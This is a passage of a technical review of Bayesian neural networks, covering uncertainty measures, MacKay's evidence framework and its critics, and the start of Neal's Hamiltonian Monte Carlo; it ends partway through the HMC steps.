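# Bayesian neural networks, from the evidence framework to Bayesian deep learning

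## What it means to put probabilities on a network's weights

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, whereas an ordinary network keeps a single value for each weight. To make a prediction, a Bayesian network averages the outputs of many weight settings, counting the more probable ones more heavily. David MacKay and Radford Neal did much of the early work in the first half of the 1990s, and the motivation has hardly changed since. A trained network returns an answer for any input, often with high confidence, even if the input resembles nothing in its training data. Yet many different weight settings may fit the training data about equally well. When those settings give different answers for a new input, the training data don't determine which is right, and a network that keeps only one setting can't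 express that uncertainty.

### A network as a function

A neural network takes in a list of numbers $x$, such as the pixels of an image, and returns one or more numbers. In a feedforward network the computation runs one way, from input to output, through layers of simple units. Neal (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, writes out the version with a single hidden layer. With one output it is

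$$h_j(x)=\tanh\Big(a_j+\sum_i u_{ij}\,x_i\Big),\qquad f(x;\theta)=b+\sum_j v_j\,h_j(x).$$

Each hidden unit $h_j$ forms a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the $a$, $u$, $v$ and $b$ together. A network with two inputs and three hidden units has 13 weights, and the largest networks have many billions, but each is still a function whose shape depends on $\theta$. For classification, the network has one output per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

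Training is a search for one good $\theta$. The designer picks a loss $L(\theta)$ that measures error on the training data, and gradient descent repeats the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The usual loss is squared error for numerical targets and cross-entropy for classes. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. Many designers add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to discourage extreme values. Training produces only one setting of the weights, even though other settings would have done nearly as well.

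### Why ordinary training finds a peak

These losses look like practical choices, but each of them is a statement about probability. Suppose the observed target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The likelihood, meaning the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the observed data $D$, is then a product over the $N$ training examples:

$$p(D\mid\theta)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{n}\big(y_n-f(x_n;\theta)\big)^2\Big).$$

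The negative logarithm of the Gaussian likelihood is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. In classification, the softmax output for the observed class is already a probability, so the negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy. Minimising either loss therefore maximises a likelihood.

Weight decay enters through the prior, the distribution over weights before any data arrive. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $s^2$, then minus the log of the prior is $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2s^2$ plus a constant, where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

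$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is the evidence, which serves to compare whole models and does not depend on $\theta$. Minus the log of the posterior is therefore, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_n\big(y_n-f(x_n;\theta)\big)^2+\frac{1}{2s^2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, identifies this as the usual sum of squares with weight decay, apart from an overall factor. MacKay had interpreted the training objective the same way a few years earlier in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*. Multiplying through by $2\sigma^2$ shows that the decay coefficient is $\sigma^2/s^2$, the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Decay should therefore be stronger when the data are noisier or when we believe more firmly that the weights are small. Someone who tunes weight decay by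 trial and error is implicitly choosing a prior.

Ordinary training stops at a peak of the posterior. Neal accepts that the peak can be a crude but useful approximation. In high dimensions, though, it can be a poor guide to where the probability lies, because probability is density times volume and there is very little volume near a point. For example, in a Gaussian over 1,000 weights, each with standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all of the probability lies in a thin shell about 32 units away from it.

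### Averaging over the posterior

The Bayesian alternative to choosing a setting is to use them all. For a new input $x^*$, the posterior predictive distribution is

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

Neal's tutorial has an example small enough to solve by brute force. A straight line divides a plane into two classes, and the prior is a distribution over lines that pass within a distance of three from the origin. There are seven labelled points. Neal drew 10,000 lines from the prior and discarded every line that misclassified any of the points, which left 450. Those 450 are a sample from the posterior. The predictive probability that a new point belongs to a class is the fraction of the remaining lines that place it there. Well inside either class's region, all the lines give the same classification, so the probability is 0 or 1. In the gap between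 the classes, the lines give different classifications and the probability changes gradually, whereas a single line would make it jump from 0 to 1.

The same example shows why the recipe does not scale. Seven data points eliminated 95.5% of the draws. With thousands of data points and thousands of weights, almost no draw from the prior would remain.

Integrals of this kind have a closed form when the exponent is quadratic in $\theta$, as in linear regression with a Gaussian prior. In a network, some weights sit inside the tanh and others multiply its output, so the squared error is a complicated function of $\theta$ and the integral has no closed form. Summing over a grid is infeasible too, because ten values for each of 13 weights make ten trillion settings, and every further weight multiplies the count by ten. The posterior also has more than one peak. Swapping two hidden units along with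 their weights, or flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, leaves the function unchanged. With three tanh units there are 3! × 2³ = 48 such rearrangements, each with identical posterior probability, and Bishop warns of many local maxima in any case. The evidence is an integral over the same space, and Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, name it as the key obstacle in large networks.

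The integral can be approximated by drawing $S$ weight settings $\theta^{(s)}$ from the posterior, or from a distribution close to it, and averaging their predictions, $\frac{1}{S}\sum_s p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta^{(s)})$. Drawing the settings is harder than computing the average.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An average probability of 0.5 for heads may mean that a coin is fair, or that it has two identical faces and nobody knows which. Aleatoric uncertainty, as with the fair coin, is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and looking at the two-faced coin would remove it. In a Bayesian network, the spread of the posterior over weights represents epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that fixing one set of weights, as ordinary networks do, removes all epistemic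 uncertainty from the prediction, even though the lack of knowledge remains.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate the two with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For class probabilities $p(y)$ it is $H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and for two classes the entropy runs from 0, when one class is certain, to 0.69, when they are equally likely. The split is

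$$\underbrace{H\big[\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\,H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ means the average over the posterior. The last term is the mutual information between outcome and weights, or how much one would expect to learn about the weights by seeing the outcome.

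Suppose the posterior contains just two weight settings, equally probable, and there are two classes. For some input, one setting gives the first class a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.55. The average prediction is 0.75, with an entropy of 0.56 nats. The two settings' own predictions have entropies of 0.20 and 0.69 nats, which average 0.44. The difference, 0.12 nats, measures how much the settings disagree. If both settings had given 0.75, the average prediction and its entropy would be the same, but the disagreement would be zero and all the uncertainty would come from randomness in the outcome. The variance of the outcome splits in a similar way: the total is 0.1875, of which 0.1475 is the average variance within each setting and 0.04 is the variance between them.

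Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy split on a toy regression problem with 750 points in three clumps and noise that varied with the input. The epistemic part rose in the gaps between clumps, where data were scarce, but total uncertainty did not single out those gaps. They then used each measure to choose which points to label next. After 150 rounds, the average log-likelihood on fresh data (higher is better) was −1.79 with the epistemic part and −1.92 with total uncertainty. On another toy problem, where the two measures behaved alike, the scores were −2.04 and −2.06. These experiments are small, but the results fit the definition. The split has since become standard practice, though Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *probly* that it has critics.

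### Scoring a model's confidence

Researchers can't compute the true posterior of a large network exactly, so they mostly judge these methods by the predictions they produce. Accuracy alone is not enough, because it doesn't measure the model's confidence in those predictions.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into a number. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes:

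$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| ,$$

where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $n$ predictions. If a model makes 600 predictions at 0.9 and gets 480 right, and makes 400 at 0.6 and gets 240 right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the ECE is 0.06.

A model can easily get a perfect ECE and still be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model which always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 700 of 1,000 medical scans are healthy and a model answers "healthy, 0.7" every time. Its confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero, but a doctor couldn't use it because it gives every scan the same answer. A better model, also with an ECE of zero, might give 750 of the scans a 0.9 probability of being healthy and be right about 675 of them, and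 give the other 250 a 0.9 probability of being diseased and be right about 225.

Log-likelihood on test data distinguishes the two models. It is the average log-probability that a model gave to the correct answers, and its negative (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss again, now computed on data the model has not seen. The constant model's NLL is 0.61 nats per scan and the better model's is 0.33. Only the true probabilities minimise NLL in expectation, so a trivial strategy cannot achieve the best expected score. The drawback is that NLL is sensitive to rare, severe errors. If a model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.001, that answer alone adds 6.9 nats to the sum before averaging.

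A further measure tests how well a model can recognise inputs unlike its training data. Each input gets an uncertainty score, such as the epistemic term above. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. The constant model would give a photograph of a cat the same score as a scan, so its AUROC is 0.5.

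### Two questions

Sommer and Rügamer argue for computing the average by sampling the posterior directly, but concede that current uses typically involve only millions of weights. In the largest case among the results they collect, sampling covered 218 million of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3, a language model from Meta.

Ovadia and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates most need testing on unfamiliar inputs, since a model corrected on familiar data can go wrong after even a mild shift. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) cites a known defect in single networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. When a training input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, such a network's confidence grows without limit. Bayesians hope that averaging over weight settings will help, because settings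 that agree near the data may disagree far from it. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this. How much the settings differ far from the data depends heavily on the prior, and Neal warns that there is no reason to believe the results if the model and prior were chosen without regard to the actual situation.

Hofman and colleagues recently compared methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single network was highly competitive at abstaining on images it was likely to get wrong, but several methods clearly beat it at detecting images from quite different collections. One of these was the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Sommer and Rügamer accept deep ensembles as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

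## MacKay's evidence framework, 1991 to 1994

Anyone training a neural network around 1990 had to choose the strength of the weight decay and the number of hidden units. People used rules of thumb, or tried several values and compared errors on data held out from training. Holding data out leaves less for training, which is a problem when data are scarce, and the comparison is noisy. The search also becomes impractical when there are many constants to set. Trying every combination of five values for 28 decay constants, the number MacKay later tuned at once, would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ training runs. MacKay proposed calculating the settings from the training data alone.

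Parts of MacKay's framework already existed. Naftali Tishby and colleagues had treated learning as inference over a distribution of networks in 1989. John Denker and Yann LeCun had used the curvature of the loss to turn a network's output into a probability distribution, and Wray Buntine and Andreas Weigend had published a Bayesian account of network training in 1991. The method for setting the constants came from Stephen Gull and John Skilling, who had developed it to reconstruct images from noisy data. In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay credits the framework to them and explains it using simple curve-fitting problems.

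### The Occam factor

The evidence is the probability of the observed data under a model whose weights are drawn at random from the prior. For a model with one weight, MacKay approximates it as the best-fit likelihood times the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's width. He calls this ratio the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the maxim against needlessly complex explanations. If the prior allows a range of 10 and the data narrow it to 0.1, the factor is 0.01. Adding that weight therefore increases the evidence only if it raises the best-fit likelihood more than a hundredfold.

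The penalty arises because a model's probabilities over all possible data sets must sum to one, so a model that can accommodate many data sets can't give high probability to each. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, calculated the effect for a case small enough to enumerate. Each point on a three-by-three grid carries one of two labels, which makes 512 possible data sets. Three of their models were linear classifiers with one, two and three weights, and a fourth had no weights and gave every data set a probability of 1/512. When the labels split cleanly between left and right, the one-weight classifier had the highest evidence. The three-weight classifier could produce the same labels, but it spread its probability over many other data sets. For labels that no straight line could separate well, the model without weights had the highest evidence.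 That model spread its probability most widely despite having no weights, so the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity.

MacKay also checked that he could use the evidence to identify a model he knew to be right. He generated noisy data from a Hermite function with three coefficients, then compared that family with polynomials, splines, radial basis functions and small neural networks. The log evidence was 42.2 nats for the Hermite family and about 27 for the best alternative, an evidence ratio of more than a million to one.

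### Calculating the decay constant

MacKay writes $\alpha$ for one over the prior variance and $\beta$ for one over the noise variance. The training objective is then

$$M(\theta)=\alpha E_W+\beta E_D,\qquad E_W=\tfrac12\sum_i\theta_i^2,\qquad E_D=\tfrac12\sum_n\big(y_n-f(x_n;\theta)\big)^2 ,$$

which is minus the log posterior, up to a constant. For given $\alpha$ and $\beta$, ordinary training finds a minimum $\theta_{MP}$. Close to it, $M$ is roughly quadratic:

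$$M(\theta)\approx M(\theta_{MP})+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{MP})^{T}A\,(\theta-\theta_{MP}).$$

Here $A$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at the minimum. Exponentiating minus this expression gives a Gaussian centred on $\theta_{MP}$ with covariance $A^{-1}$. This is the Laplace approximation to the posterior. The volume under an unnormalised Gaussian has a closed form, so the evidence does too. With $k$ weights and $N$ target values,

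$$\log p(D\mid\alpha,\beta)\approx-\beta E_D-\alpha E_W-\tfrac12\log\det A+\tfrac k2\log\alpha+\tfrac N2\log\beta-\tfrac N2\log2\pi ,$$

where both errors take their values at the minimum. The term $\beta E_D$ measures misfit. The next three terms are the log of the Occam factor for many weights.

That factor is easier to understand one direction at a time. The Hessian is $A=\alpha I+\beta B$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $B$ holds the second derivatives of $E_D$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $\beta B$ measures how tightly the data constrain the weights along one direction in weight space. The posterior is narrower than the prior along that direction by a factor of $\sqrt{\alpha/(\lambda_i+\alpha)}$. If four directions have eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 1, the four factors multiply to about 0.02, which lowers the log evidence by 3.9 nats. The first two directions,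 which the data determine well, account for 3.5 of those nats.

To find the best $\alpha$, MacKay differentiates the log evidence and sets the result to zero. At the maximum,

$$2\alpha E_W=\gamma,\qquad \gamma=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

Each term in $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the data dominate in that direction and near 0 when the prior does, so $\gamma$ is the effective number of well-determined parameters. For the same four eigenvalues the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, which sum to about 2.5. The network has four weights, but the data have fixed only about two and a half of them. Differentiating with respect to $\beta$ gives $2\beta E_D=N-\gamma$. Together the two conditions supply the re-estimation rules

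$$\alpha\leftarrow\frac{\gamma}{\sum_i\theta_i^2},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\frac{N-\gamma}{\sum_n\big(y_n-f(x_n;\theta)\big)^2}.$$

The new prior variance, $1/\alpha$, is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of weights that the data have determined. The noise estimate corrects for overfitting just as a sample variance does when one divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$, because each well-determined weight fits about one data point's worth of noise. If the four squared weights sum to 5, the first update halves $\alpha$ to 0.5. With the eigenvalues unchanged, $\gamma$ then rises to 2.8, because a weaker prior lets the data determine more of the weights. In practice, one trains for a while, updates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and repeats until both stop changing. The rules are exact when $M$ is quadratic, but for a network they ignore how $B$ changes as the weights move.

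### The robot arm, and a prior that failed

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, applied the method to neural networks. He tested it on a simulated robot arm, where the network had to predict the two coordinates of the hand from two joint angles. He trained about 100 networks on 200 noisy examples, varying the number of hidden units and the random starting weights. The evidence was highest for networks with 10 to 12 hidden units, which had 52 to 62 weights fitted to 400 target values.

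At first, though, the evidence predicted test error poorly because the prior used a single $\alpha$ for all weights. This assumes that the weights are of comparable size, but weights in different parts of a network have different units. Switching the joint angles from radians to degrees, for example, multiplies the inputs by 57. To compute the same function, the input weights must shrink by the same factor while the other weights stay the same. The total penalty and the evidence therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of units. MacKay gave separate decay constants to three groups: the input weights, the hidden units' biases (the constants added to their sums), and the weights and biases of the outputs. Each group has its own $\gamma$ and update. With this prior, the evidence rose, test error fell, and the two became well correlated.

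David Wolpert's *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* objects that MacKay had revised his model while looking at the test set. A separate validation set would have been legitimate, but anyone who has one could use it to set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ directly. MacKay considered the failure useful because it exposed a bad assumption, which he thought tuning $\alpha$ by test error would have hidden. Wolpert's objection weakens the robot arm as evidence that the method predicts generalisation, but it does not affect the argument about units, which needs no test set.

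Better support came from the Danish meat industry, where Thodberg, in *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, predicted the fat content of minced pork from the light it transmitted at 100 wavelengths, condensed into ten inputs. He used three decay constants and trained networks with one to eight hidden units. Networks with high evidence tended to have low test error. Thodberg averaged the 12 networks with three hidden units whose log evidence exceeded −270, weighting them equally because he did not trust the evidence enough to set the weights by it. This committee's error was 6% below its members' average, and 21% below that of a non-Bayesian network whose training he had stopped early to limit overfitting. Pruning connections from larger networks slightly lowered both the evidence and the accuracy.

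### Error bars and their cost

The same Gaussian gives error bars on predictions. Over the width of the posterior, one treats the output as a linear function of the weights, with gradient $g$ at the new input $x^*$. The predictive variance is then

$$\sigma^2(x^*)=\frac1\beta+g^{T}A^{-1}g .$$

The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. In MacKay's curve-fitting examples, the epistemic part widened where data were sparse. The error bars assume that the model is right, and one data point close to a sharp jump lay well outside them because the model did not allow for jumps. Thodberg added a term for disagreement among the committee's members, which a Gaussian around one minimum leaves out.

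All of this requires the whole matrix $A$, including the off-diagonal entries that record how weights trade off against each other. Suppose two weights affect the training outputs only through their sum, and

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}51&50\\50&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The data do not constrain the difference between the two weights, so its variance is 2, as under the prior. Dropping the off-diagonal entries reduces that variance to 0.04. A new input whose output depends on the difference would get error bars seven times too narrow. The Occam factor would also be wrong by a factor of five.

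Inverting a $k\times k$ matrix takes on the order of $k^3$ operations, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the work by eight. The time was negligible for MacKay's networks, which had a few hundred weights. With a million weights, $A$ has a trillion entries, so modern Laplace methods simplify the matrix or restrict it to part of the network. The Gaussian shape is also an assumption. Thodberg reported a belief that it holds well when there are at least three training examples per weight, but Neal rejected it and used sampling instead.

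### Automatic relevance determination

If three decay constants are better than one, it is natural to go further and give each input its own. MacKay and Neal called this automatic relevance determination (ARD). All weights leading from input $c$ to the hidden units share a constant $\alpha_c$, with the update

$$\alpha_c\leftarrow\frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_{i\in c}\theta_i^2}.$$

In a finite data set, even an irrelevant input correlates slightly with the target by chance, and ordinary weight decay leaves it with small but harmful weights. The data determine those weights poorly, so under ARD $\gamma_c$ is small and $\alpha_c$ grows. A larger $\alpha_c$ shrinks the weights further, and repeated updates reduce the input's effect almost to zero.

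MacKay used ARD in a prediction competition run by the American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers from December 1992 to April 1993. According to *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, one part supplied 2,926 hourly records of a building's use of electricity, cooling water and heating water, together with the weather. Entrants had to predict the next 54 days. Nobody knew how far back the weather mattered, so MacKay included moving averages over several time spans and used ARD to determine which were relevant. His networks had four to eight hidden units and 28 decay and noise constants, and each took about a day to train on a workstation. In the other part, entrants had to predict a sun-tracking sensor's readings from those of four fixed sensors.

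MacKay won by a clear margin. The scores below are root-mean-square errors as a percentage of the target's mean, so lower is better. For the column without ARD, he trained the finished networks further with only three constants.

| Target | With ARD | Without ARD | Runner-up | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
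| Heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| Solar sensor | 3.20 | – | 2.75 | 6.19 |

Almost all of the margin over the runner-up came from the heating-water target. The relation between heating and outdoor temperature shifted after the training period, and MacKay's networks predicted the shift, unlike most entries. ARD was not directly responsible, because the networks did slightly better on this target after he switched it off. It helped more clearly on held-out data from the training period, where removing it raised the error by 5% to 30%. MacKay thought its main contribution may have been to guide his choice of inputs. On the solar problem, it correctly discarded the time-delayed readings and the day of the week, which he had included without thinking about the physics.

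The competition was a weaker test of the evidence itself. MacKay set the constants within each network by maximising the evidence, but he found it "problematic" to calculate its value accurately enough to compare networks. He therefore used validation error to rank the networks and to choose the size of his committees.

### Optimise the constants or integrate them out?

Strictly, Bayes' rule calls for averaging over $\alpha$, since its value is unknown, and MacKay's method picks the single best value. Wolpert argued that this was both wrong and unnecessary, because the integral over $\alpha$ has a closed form. Buntine and Weigend had already done it that way. With a prior that is flat in $\log\alpha$, the result is a prior on the weights alone,

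$$p(\theta)\propto\Big(\sum_i\theta_i^2\Big)^{-k/2}.$$

One can then look for the peak of the exact posterior without re-estimating anything. Wolpert's version, which uses a prior flat in $\alpha$ itself, has a slightly different exponent. He noted that when the noise level is known, the exact posterior peaks at $\theta=0$ whatever the data. He agreed that this answer is silly and blamed MacKay's choice of prior. But it is the correct peak for that prior, so he considered MacKay's different answer entirely approximation error.

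MacKay replied in *Hyperparameters* (1996) that the peak is the wrong thing to look for. In his example, four widgets each have an unknown property, and measurements with a noise level of 1 give 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Maximising the evidence gives $\alpha=0.124$ and estimates of 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5, each with an error bar of 0.9. Integrating $\alpha$ out first and then finding the peak gives nearly the same estimates. Adding four unmeasured widgets doesn't change the evidence method's results for the first four, but it shrinks the other method's estimates to 0.04, −0.04, 0.035 and −0.035, with error bars of only 0.11.

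The effective decay constant is $k/\sum_i\theta_i^2$ at the peak of the integrated posterior and $\gamma/\sum_i\theta_i^2$ in MacKay's method. Using $k$ means counting all eight widgets as information about the spread of the property, including the four that nobody has measured. Neural networks usually have many weights that are undetermined in the same way. The integrated posterior's peak near zero holds little probability, like the centre of the 1,000-weight Gaussian described earlier. Shrinking that Gaussian's standard deviation by 1% would make its central density about 20,000 times higher.

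MacKay agreed that averaging over everything is the ideal. Picking one $\alpha$ comes close to it when the data determine $\alpha$ well, and the uncertainty in $\log\alpha$ is roughly $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$. He judged that a $\gamma$ of about 3 is often enough. For smaller $\gamma$, he recommended integrating over $\alpha$ after the weights. He made the same case in *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters* (1999). The widget example seems decisive on how to place a Gaussian.

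Wolpert's other point is stronger. He argued that the real prior is the average over all values of $\alpha$, and that someone has to choose it before seeing any data. He was answering MacKay's statement that one can compare priors in the light of the data, which may suggest that the method removes the need for a subjective choice. MacKay concedes the point in an aside in *Bayesian Interpolation*.

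### Does higher evidence mean better predictions?

Thirty years later the argument resumed over much larger networks. Researchers had revived the Laplace estimate of the evidence as a way of choosing between architectures, and Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argued that the evidence is the wrong quantity for the job even when one can compute it exactly. By the rules of probability, the log evidence is a sum of predictions made one data point at a time:

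$$\log p(D)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(D_n\mid D_1,\dots,D_{n-1}).$$

The late terms resemble a test on new data. The early terms measure how well the model predicts when it has been trained on almost no data, and they count just as much. A model with a vague prior can predict poorly at first, improve quickly, and end up with excellent predictions but low evidence.

Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate this with 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies. A model with all nine frequencies fitted the curve well, and one with three was too simple. But the log evidence was 53.8 for the simple model and 28.9 for the correct one, and the simple model had the higher evidence until there were nearly 300 points. This happened because the prior assigned high frequencies the same expected strength as low ones. With a better prior, the nine-frequency model predicted well on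 both small and large data sets.

They then trained 25 image classifiers of varying depth and width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs, and compared the ranking by Laplace evidence with the ranking by test accuracy. Under a strong prior ($\alpha=100$), the rankings partly agreed. As the prior weakened to $\alpha=0.1$ and then 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although test accuracy barely changed.

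Part of this comes from the Laplace approximation, which measures the volume of only one peak of the posterior, while large networks have many. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the error with a single weight $w$ that affects the data only through $\sin w$. Widening the prior brings in more peaks that fit the data equally well, so the true evidence stays about constant, but the Laplace estimate falls steadily because it still counts only one. Thodberg had corrected for the identical peaks that come from rearranging hidden units, but that correction misses peaks where the network computes a different function.

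Defenders of the evidence can reply that MacKay did not recommend a fixed, arbitrary $\alpha$. When Lotfi and colleagues tuned a separate constant for each layer, the correlation became positive again, much as it had on the robot arm. But a single tuned constant was not enough for the plain convolutional networks, and Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody has a rule for how many constants to tune. Defenders can also cite theorems in which higher evidence gives a tighter bound on a model's expected error on new data. Those bounds assume that the model is fixed before anyone looks at the data, so they no longer hold once someone searches for the prior with the highest evidence.

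The search can itself lead to overfitting. MacKay had discussed the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data that occurred and so has very high evidence. He dismissed it because it belongs to a vast class of similar hypotheses, each of which deserves a tiny prior probability. Lotfi and colleagues showed that a flexible enough prior can approach this case in practice. They used a small neural network as the mean function of a prior over curves and tuned it by maximising the evidence. The resulting model overfitted the training points and made confident but wrong predictions beyond them.

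The two sides are closer on the central point than the dispute suggests. In 1992 MacKay had already listed reasons why evidence and test error might diverge. For example, two models can make identical best-fit predictions but differ in evidence if one was more complex before seeing the data. Lotfi and colleagues accept the evidence as a way to compare fixed hypotheses. For choosing among trained networks, they propose dropping the early terms of the sum and scoring only the later points, given the earlier ones. This conditional version correlated positively with accuracy at every prior strength they report. The match was weaker for the largest convolutional networks because they were overconfident, and recalibrating them improved it. The drawback is that some of the data no longer count towards the score, so the method partly returns to using held-out data, which MacKay had wanted to avoid.

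## Neal's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 1992 to 2006

MacKay's calculations all approximate the posterior with a Gaussian centred on one of its peaks. Radford Neal, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, avoided this approximation in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (Neal, 1992). He used simulation to draw weight settings from the posterior, then averaged their predictions. In principle, a long enough simulation brings this average arbitrarily close to the exact posterior predictive, whereas more computing cannot remove the error from a Gaussian of the wrong shape.

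### Where a Gaussian fails

A Gaussian at one peak leaves out other peaks that give different functions, and even a single peak may not look like a Gaussian. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$, as it roughly is for a tanh unit with a small input. The prior standard deviations are 1, and the only observation is an output of 1 with a noise level of 0.1. Any pair whose product is close to 1 fits, so the posterior follows a curved ridge from large $u$ and small $v$ to small $u$ and large $v$. The Laplace approximation replaces this ridge with an ellipse centred near $u=v=1$. One standard deviation along the ellipse's long axis, at about $u=1.5$ and $v=0.5$, the product is 0.74, which misses the observation by 2.6 noise levels. At two standard deviations the product is about zero, which misses by ten noise levels. The Gaussian would fit better with more data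 at other inputs, which would bring out the bend in the tanh and determine $u$ and $v$ separately.

Neal considered a network with a few hidden units an unreasonable model, because the function being modelled is seldom a sum of a few tanh curves. He preferred to use as many units as the computer could handle and rely on the prior to prevent overfitting. In his 1994 thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, he designed priors that approach a sensible limit as the number of units goes to infinity. His networks could therefore have more weights than training examples, which is when a Gaussian approximation is least reliable.

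### Sampling with a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a sequence of weight settings in which each new setting depends, partly at random, only on the one before. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) chooses new settings by a rule that makes the chain visit each region, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published the classic rule in 1953. It proposes a small random change to the current setting A, giving B, and accepts B with probability $\min(1, P(B)/P(A))$, where $P$ is the posterior probability. After a rejection, the chain stays at A and counts it again. The intractable evidence $p(D)$ cancels in the ratio, so the rule doesn't need it. Once the chain has reached the posterior distribution, moves from A to B happen at a rate proportional to $P(A)\min(1,P(B)/P(A))$, which equals the smaller of $P(A)$ and $P(B)$. Moves from B to A happen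 at the same rate, so the distribution stays the same. One discards the early part of the run and averages predictions over the rest.

The sampler is slow. In the earlier example of a Gaussian over 1,000 weights, each with a standard deviation of 1, it accepts only one proposal in nine if each proposal changes every weight by a random amount of about 0.1. The accepted changes point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so a weight needs about 100 of them, or nearly 900 proposals, to move by one standard deviation. Larger changes don't help, because almost every random direction leads out of the thin shell where the probability is concentrated.

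### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, step by step

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids the random walk by following the gradient of the posterior. Simon Duane and three fellow physicists had published it in 1987 as hybrid Monte Carlo. The method treats the weights as the position of a puck sliding without friction over a landscape. The height of the landscape, or potential energy, is minus the log posterior. For fixed prior and noise variances, this is MacKay's training objective $M(\theta)$ up to a constant. The puck also has a momentum $r$, with one component for each weight, so the total energy is

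$$H(\theta,r)=M(\theta)+\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2 .$$

The sampler draws $\theta$ and $r$ jointly from a density proportional to $e^{-H}$. This density factorises into $e^{-M(\theta)}$ and a standard Gaussian for $r$, so discarding $r$ leaves samples of $\theta$ from the posterior.

1. Draw every component of $r$ afresh from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Simulate the motion for $L$ leapfrog steps of size $\varepsilon$, each consisting of
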